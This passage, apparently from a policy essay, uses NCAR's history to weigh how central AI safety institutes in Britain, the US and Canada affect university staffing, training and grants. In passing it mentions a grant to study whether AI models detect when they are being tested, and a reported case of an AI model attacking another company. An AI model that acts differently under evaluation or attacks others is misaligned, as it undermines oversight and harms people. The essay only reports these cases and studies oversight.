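| Fixed supply | 300 | 30 | 270 | 300 | −30 |
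| Doubles for other reasons | 600 | 30 | 570 | 600 | −30 |
| Center attracts 30 of the 300 newcomers | 600 | 30 | 570 | 570 | 0 |
| Center attracts all 300 newcomers | 600 | 30 | 570 | 300 | +270 |

In a field that doubles in six years, departments and other employers would barely notice the loss of scientists to the center. If the center hired all 30 of its scientists on the first day, steady growth would bring the number working elsewhere back to 300 in about ten months. But if the field would have doubled without the center, other employers would still have 30 fewer scientists than they could have had. The center offsets this loss when it brings as many newcomers into the field as it employs, which in this example is a tenth of the growth.

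Higher pay alone does not plausibly explain the last row. A 10 percent pay rise would double the number of meteorologists only if the elasticity of their supply with respect to pay were 10. So if NCAR did attract many people to meteorology, it must have done so mainly by making the subject look exciting or secure.

### NCAR's first and second decades

The real pool of atmospheric scientists was somewhere between these examples. The earlier estimate was about 115 doctorates over the six years to 1965, and the National Science Foundation's table lists another 169 from 1966 to 1969 and 682 in the 1970s. In astronomy, about a quarter of those who earned doctorates around 1960 and 1965 eventually left the field. If the same share left meteorology, then ignoring retirement and immigration, the pool grew from 300 to about 390 by the end of 1965, 510 by the end of 1969 and 1,020 by the end of 1979.

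Thirty scientists are equal to 26 percent of the number of doctorates awarded in the first six years, but only 4 percent of the number awarded in the 1970s. The example with a nearly fixed supply, Goolsbee's finding about pay and Waldinger's finding about lost scientists are therefore better guides to the early 1960s. It is harder to say whether NCAR also raised salaries, because nobody has compared meteorologists' pay before and after it opened.

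The 1970s fit the example with a growing supply better, although the pool took about ten years to double instead of six. That is close to the normal rate for American science. The National Academies found that the annual number of doctorates in all fields had doubled about once a decade for a century, so one can't assume that NCAR caused the growth. Whatever its cause, the growth let departments replace people more easily than in 1961.

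By then, there may have been a shortage of jobs rather than scientists, as there was in astronomy. In that case, Borjas and Doran's study is the more relevant one. A young scientist who took a job in Boulder in 1975 might otherwise have become a professor, but might also have spent several years in temporary posts or left research. The department that trained this person could not have kept them anyway, so it would have lost nothing when NCAR hired them.

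## What the case implies for central AI safety institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, close to the 108 scientists that NCAR's planners wanted by 1965. It is one of several AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and do or fund research on their risks. Like NCAR, these institutes hire people whom universities also want to employ, and some institutes offer professors money and equipment in return.

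NCAR's history is a fairly good guide to what an institute should share with universities, but a poorer guide to hiring, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more. A professor who turns down an institute may still leave the university for a company.

### The dispute

One argument for a central institute is that it can get access to models and computing that most university groups lack. Few of these groups can afford to run experiments on the largest AI models, and companies rarely let them study a model before its release. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It can pass some of this on. *The Alignment Project*, its grant program for research on making AI systems act as people intend, offers grant holders computing credits for experiments "beyond typical academic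 reach" and help from an AISI researcher. An institute also gives new PhDs who want to work on AI risks an alternative to working at a company.

Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, said that an earlier £5 million grant program "directly supports researchers" working on the most urgent risks, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, welcomed his country's institute in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) and called substantial investment in safety research essential. Both were arguing for research money, which a government can spend without building a central laboratory.

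The case against central AI safety institutes is the one Houghton and Neiburger made about meteorology in 1958. A professor who joins an institute usually takes on fewer students, or none, and in a young field the department may have nobody else who can supervise them.

The best-known evidence on AI professors leaving universities concerns moves to companies. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin tracked more than 200 AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Some kept a part-time university post. Students from universities that had lost professors founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for the loss of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Gofman and Jin think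 the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI.

Gofman and Jin measured startups rather than doctorates, and a university near many technology companies might lose professors and produce founders for related reasons. They checked whether changes affecting whole cities or universities explained their result and found this unlikely. The result fits Waldinger's finding that departments suffer most from losing outstanding scientists. It should also apply, at least in part, to a government institute, since a student who loses a supervisor to government is not much better off than one who loses a supervisor to a company.

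### Three institutes

| | Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | C$50 million over five years |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of Britain's total | Mostly works through other bodies |
| Main links with universities | Grants, joint projects and academics in senior posts | Advice through a consortium, guest researchers | Grants to researchers at universities and national AI institutes |

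AISI grew quickly. It had 24 researchers in February 2024 and wanted to triple that number within the year, according to UKTN (2024). Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and became research director at that time. Christopher Summerfield came from Oxford and later became a research director too (Wadham College, *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute*). Yarin Gal, another professor, has also held that title.

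Academics don't always have to resign from a university to work at the AI Security Institute, which offers secondments and consulting contracts as well as ordinary jobs. Its careers page doesn't give the number of secondments or consulting contracts. Without those numbers, it is impossible to work out how much teaching time universities have lost, because a department that lends a professor for one day a week loses far less than one whose professor moves to London permanently.

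AISI's funding is likely to grow. The government's 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026 but did not specify the period it covers.

Some of AISI's work already goes to outsiders. Its academic program has included projects with professors at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon and a survey with Oxford, according to AISI's *Academic engagement*. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000, which drew more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and nonprofits.

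The Alignment Project is larger, awarding more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. AISI leads the project, but the money comes from a coalition that includes other governments, charities and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. One grant pays for five people at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, to work full time for two years on whether AI models can detect when they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

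If we assume a researcher costs £100,000 a year, £27 million would pay for about 135 people for two years. That is more than the minimum figure for AISI's own technical staff. But the grants also go to people abroad and outside universities, and it is easier to use them to fund students than to replace a supervisor.

The grants may not last, either. AISI does not expect to run a similar program in 2026, though it does expect to offer other academic grants. If the first round lasts two years, it is worth £13.5 million a year, equal to about a fifth of AISI's annual budget. In the 1970s, NSF's atmospheric division spent more on core research grants than it could have spent on NCAR, even counting all its facilities. The comparison is unfair to AISI, whose budget also pays for testing, and it omits other funders of university AI research. Still, AISI's grants are much smaller relative to the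 institute than NSF's grants were relative to NCAR.

The American institute has less to offer. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

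Reports disagree about how far the American center's budget lags behind that of Britain's AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's budget at almost six times the center's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts AISI's budget at about eight times the center's. AISI's £66 million was worth about $88 million at the July 2026 exchange rate, which makes the ratio closer to the second estimate.

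The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent agency, states in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the center's purpose is to be industry's main contact in the federal government. The center's listed duties cover companies, other agencies and foreign governments but give universities no role of their own. Academics can still take part. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited applications for guest researcher arrangements in December 2025, and a consortium of more than 280 organizations, including universities, has advised on measurement standards. Joining a consortium takes almost no staff from a department, but it doesn't fund any students.

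Canada chose nearly the opposite design. Its institute works through the National Research Council and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit that funds scientists at other institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR received C$27 million for an independent research program. If this is part of the institute's C$50 million, more than half of the budget goes to outside research. The program's two directors work at the universities of Montréal and Toronto.

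The grants are small. CIFAR spent C$2.4 million on twelve projects in 2025. Ten of them received C$100,000 each, enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Four more projects, also part of the Alignment Project, each received C$165,000 for a year (CIFAR, 2026). Canadian professors can therefore study AI safety without leaving their departments, but the program has no large team in one place, as AISI does.

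Canada also helps universities pay for AI professors and their laboratories. In May 2026 CIFAR committed C$24 million to 42 professors at nine universities, or about C$570,000 each, according to The Logic (2026). These professors work on AI in general, and the program is separate from the safety institute. But it addresses the fear of losing supervisors most directly, because it pays them to stay. By that month the program had committed all its money, and its future depended on a new national strategy.

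### The 1959 calculation again

NCAR's planners compared the center's permanent posts in atmospheric science with the number of new doctorates. The same calculation for AISI can start from their assumptions that half the staff would come from the field and that half of those would be permanent.

| Step | NCAR, as planned in 1959 | AISI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research posts | 108 | 100, a minimum that includes engineers |
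| Trained in the field | 54 | 50, assumed |
| Of these, permanent | 27 | 25, assumed |
| New doctorates over six years | 60 | Unknown |
| Existing researchers | About 300 | Unknown |

The important rows are the last two. NCAR's 27 permanent scientists would have equaled 45 percent of the doctorates awarded over six years and 9 percent of the existing researchers. For AISI's 25 to equal no larger shares, AI safety would need about nine new doctorates a year and 280 researchers.

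Those thresholds are probably too low, because nothing in AISI's figures suggests that half its staff are visitors or that half were trained in other subjects. If all 100 staff were permanent and came from AI safety research, the field would need about 37 doctorates a year and 1,100 researchers. The calculation can't go further without counts of both groups.

Counting them would first require defining who qualifies, since a thesis on AI safety might come from a department of computer science, statistics or philosophy. AISI is hiring from an enormous pool if any machine learning researcher can move into safety work, but a much smaller one if it needs people who already study the risks of advanced models. The 300 applications for AISI's earlier grants suggest that at least a few hundred people or groups were interested, though many may not have been specialists.

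AISI can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, so it could recruit several researchers from one British department and still have a tiny effect on the worldwide pool. NCAR's planners expected to recruit abroad too, but they had to build their staff in a country that produced ten doctorates a year in the field.

AISI also grew faster than NCAR's planners intended NCAR to grow. It went from 24 researchers in February 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by June 2026, an increase of at least 33 a year, compared with 20 in the NCAR plan. The two AISI figures may not count exactly the same jobs. But if most of the recruits came from universities, departments had little time to train replacements.

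### Competition from companies

In the earlier model, the center hired from a fixed pool, so each scientist it hired was one fewer for another employer. The same is true of a central AI safety institute, but the employer that loses a researcher may be an AI company rather than a university.

Suppose an institute hires ten professors. If all ten would have stayed at their universities, the universities lose ten. If six would soon have left for companies, the universities lose only four. And if five of the ten later return to teaching, while professors who join companies never return, the universities end up with one more professor than they would have had without the institute. An institute could therefore strengthen departments by employing professors for a few years who would otherwise have left for companies.

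Hiring from companies can still take staff from universities, though. When AISI recruited Irving from Google DeepMind, no department lost a professor directly, but the company could have hired his replacement from a university. Nobody can tell whether it did from an announcement about one appointment.

Government institutes are also poorly placed to compete on pay. The AI Security Institute makes most of its offers at £65,000 to £145,000, according to its September 2026 job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*. At the top of that range, the base salary is only £74,605, and a special allowance for technical staff makes up the rest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts the American center needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

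AISI's salaries are probably high enough to attract postdoctoral researchers, whom British universities generally pay less than £65,000. Such an institute could take researchers from universities while losing its own staff to companies. Universities would then pay to train researchers for both. NCAR faced some competition from industry and government, but no employer in meteorology had as much money as today's AI companies.

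### Doctorates and deadlines

The number of doctorates was a reasonable measure of NCAR's effect because research in atmospheric science usually required one. In AI, this measure may miss much of an institute's effect. AISI tests applicants for technical jobs with interviews and coding exercises, and the American center has sought software engineers and cybersecurity experts as well as research scientists. If a talented student can get such a job without finishing a PhD, an institute might reduce the number of doctorates while increasing the number of people who work on AI safety. The universities would still be worse off by this reference's definition.

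It is also too early to look for a recruitment effect. AISI dates from 2023, and many students who started a PhD that year will not have finished. Any effect of NCAR on recruitment would have shown up mainly in the 1970s. Students losing their supervisors and courses going untaught would be the first signs of harm, so those are the things to count now.

Urgency also affects how much student training a government might sensibly give up. The American center assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after its release in June 2026, and the result would have been of little use if it had come years later, once a new generation of PhDs had been trained. Obernolte told the July hearing that OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had attacked another company made the center's work more urgent. Someone who expects serious danger within a few years could decide that a professor should test models now,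 even if five students never get trained, while someone who expects the problem to last for decades should worry much more about the students. NCAR's planners could wait for new graduates because the atmosphere would not change much in the meantime.

### Who runs the institute

University scientists governed NCAR through UCAR from the start. AISI, by contrast, belongs to the British government, which moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). Hogarth warned at the time that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random (Raconteur, *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*). The following month, Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and startup founder, became AISI's director (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

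The American center has been less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new leader, Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor resigned within months. According to Transformer, in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, though the center's website later listed its assessment of GLM-5.2. Academics need publications to get their next university job, so an institute that keeps its work secret is a bad place for a professor who hopes to go back. AISI, by contrast, offers its staff opportunities to publish.

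A university consortium would have its own difficulties. Some AISI jobs require security clearance, and companies that show unreleased models to a government may not want to show them to dozens of universities. UCAR's members could study the atmosphere without needing a company's permission.

### Which parts of NCAR to copy

NCAR's history most strongly supports sharing equipment, because universities use its computers and aircraft, though that doesn't prove their departments are stronger for it. An AI safety institute could do the same by reserving computing time for university groups. AISI already gives away some of its testing software, including Inspect. Access to unreleased models would be harder to share because AI companies control it.

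The case also suggests pairing a central AI safety institute with a large, separate grant program for universities. NCAR grew while NSF was also making large grants to universities, so the universities' relatively good record comes from a field that had both a central laboratory and separate grants. This doesn't prove that the grants made up for any harm NCAR did, but creating an institute without such grants would copy only half of the arrangement.

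The Blue Book also recommended that the institute not distribute federal research money to universities. AISI departs from this by giving grants to groups whose members it may want to hire, while Canada's use of CIFAR is closer to the rule. NCAR's experience doesn't show that this separation improved research. The main argument for it is that professors can criticize a laboratory more freely when it doesn't decide their grants.

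Kratsios told Congress that he wanted experts to come for "tours of duty", but NCAR's record gives reason for caution about temporary posts. Most of its early visitors came only for a summer, and by 1966 university reviewers were asking for more turnover among the permanent staff. An institute could improve on NCAR by agreeing on a return date with the expert's department and paying for a replacement supervisor while the expert is away. NCAR's early rules, as Hallgren summarizes them, required neither, so the evidence for these measures comes from studies of departments that lost professors rather than from NCAR.

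There is less evidence for fellowships. The planners started them before they had a laboratory, which was sensible because training takes so long, but the first competition produced only four awards. An AI institute could fund students before it starts hiring their supervisors. It is too late for AISI and the American center to follow that order, but they could still fund students.

University control is the hardest feature to copy, and it is also the one most easily misread. UCAR's independence let it sue the government in 2026 and keep the supercomputer, at least for now, which an office inside a ministry couldn't easily do. This helped NCAR survive, which is different from helping departments grow. A government that won't give up control could still copy the 1964 Council of Members, in which universities reviewed NCAR's work without managing it. Such a council could ask an institute each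 year how many professors it had hired, how many had gone back, and who was supervising their students.
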